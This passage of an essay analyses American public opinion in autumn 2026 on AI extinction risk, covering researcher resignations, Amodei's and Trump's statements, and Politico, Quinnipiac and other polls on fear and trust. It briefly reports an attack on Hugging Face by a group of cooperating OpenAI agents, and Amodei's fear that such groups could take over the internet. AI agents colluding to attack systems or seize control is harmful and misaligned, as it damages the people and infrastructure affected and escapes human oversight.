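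The comparison with tobacco also fails in an important respect, because cigarette makers jointly denied that smoking was dangerous, while the heads of several leading AI companies warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Outsiders therefore hear one part of the industry accuse another of inventing the risk, and both have money at stake.

### September to November 2026

The dispute became a national political issue within a week. On Monday 7 September, the engineer Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and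 that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. The other, Samuel Marks, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

The marketing theory does not explain these statements well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and few companies would want their own safety staff to tell investors that the company had no plan. But critics could still point to the companies' conduct. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done, but OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

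On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI agents had worked together. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

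Trump replied on 14 September in six social media posts. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". He compared the warnings to those about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, and argued that only China would benefit from a slowdown. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The same day he telephoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

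In 2023 people could laugh at the idea of extinction without blaming anyone for it. Trump called the warnings a hoax and named several culprits, including Democrats and the companies' own leaders. He still denied that machines would take over, so the older doubt had not disappeared. But most of what he wrote concerned who was behind the warnings and who would gain from them, and he offered almost no argument about what machines can do.

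The United Nations human rights chief called for urgent action against "unprecedented risks", and diplomats expected the Security Council to discuss AI the following week. China's minister of state security also published a warning, but he was mainly worried that foreign powers would use AI against China.

Trump's tone softened within weeks. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. On these occasions, at least, he no longer called the whole danger invented, but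 his policy had changed much less than his language.

### Two polls that September

The firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The poll began the day after Amodei's essay and was under way when Trump posted, so it cannot show what effect the posts had. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune breaks the 63% down into 17% who thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

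The 17% may not all expect AI to destroy humanity. A person can be almost certain that it could, in the sense of having the power to, and still think it probably won't.

Most people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk from AI. The share was 70% among Harris's voters and 60% among Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". They differed more about what to do. Overall, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Trump's voters were more evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

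The pollsters also asked why AI leaders warn of human extinction. About half of respondents said the leaders genuinely believe the warnings, 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter chose neither. Merchant's accusation was therefore familiar to the public by 2026, but only a minority accepted it.

Quinnipiac University's poll of 30 September asked about trust more generally.

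| Quinnipiac's question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Which worries you more? | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, AI agents acting on their own 33% |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
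| What should American companies do about powerful AI? | Stop until someone can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down 47% |

Since 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must have shared the leaders' stated fear while distrusting them.

People can hold both attitudes at once, because the warning can itself be a reason for the distrust. Passengers may believe a bus driver who says the brakes are failing and still think badly of him for setting off. Coxon similarly accused his employers of racing ahead with something they knew to be dangerous.

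The polls also measured different kinds of trust. Politico asked whether leaders mean what they say about extinction, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in general. If about half of Americans think the leaders are sincere but only 24% trust them, then roughly a quarter or more think they're sincere but don't trust them. This estimate is rough because the polls used different samples and methods. Some people will also have come to fear AI without listening to any executive. Participants in Engagious' focus groups found the Hugging Face attack more convincing than the executives' warnings, and they could be alarmed by what the models from Altman's company had done without trusting him.

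People who distrust company leaders should want someone else to check their work. More people supported independent standards than worried about human extinction, so many who aren't worried about extinction must support the standards too. A politician who wants a law on such standards does not have to decide whether Amodei is sincere.

### Whom people trust instead

A poll about company leaders cannot show whether people trust advocates who have nothing to sell, and the closest evidence is about scientists. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that Americans would rather have independent scientists make decisions about AI than any other group in the survey. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share who distrust each group from the share who trust it.

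| Group | Result | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scientists | 54% trust them a lot or some to decide about AI | Washington AI Network |
| The general public | 47% | Washington AI Network |
| State governments | 41% | Washington AI Network |
| Congress | 36% | Washington AI Network |
| Heads of AI companies | 13% trust them a lot, 34% not at all | Washington AI Network |
| AI companies | −14 | Morning Consult |
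| Large technology companies | −18 | Morning Consult |
| News organisations | −22 | Morning Consult |

The low figure for news organisations matters to advocates because most people hear warnings through journalists. But Morning Consult asked about using AI, and someone who distrusts a newspaper that writes articles with a chatbot may still believe its report of a resignation.

Trust in the heads of AI companies varies with experience of AI. Among the 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day, 44% trust company heads and 34% trust Congress. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that people who described themselves as experienced with AI were more open to guidance from the companies, while people who scored well on its test of AI knowledge more readily accepted that the risks are real. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so it had an interest in finding that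 informed people agree with it.

Trusting scientists does not seem to make people more afraid of AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and sorted them by their general regard for science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Among those with high regard, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those with low regard. The high-regard group was also much more likely to support AI research (75% against 50%). People who admire science may see AI as one of its achievements, which would make scientists' warnings about it less persuasive to them.

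Eom and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but hardly differed in how much risk they perceived. On perceived risk, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were in the top two categories. If that is right, much of the party divide that YouGov measured in September 2026 developed within a year, although the two surveys worded their questions differently.

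The Associated Press poll that found most Americans thought AI was moving too fast also found little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Conservatives in Engagious' groups accepted particular safety rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucrats. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Neither conservatives nor liberals were much impressed when Engagious played an optimistic script about AI bringing longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and most participants did not believe many of its claims.

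None of these pollsters seems to have asked about the nonprofits that have warned about AI the longest. The public may group MIRI or the Center for AI Safety with independent scientists, with lobbyists or with the companies, and many people have probably never heard of either. Even the public's goodwill towards scientists is hard for advocates to use, because eminent AI researchers were split over the May 2023 statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed but LeCun did not.
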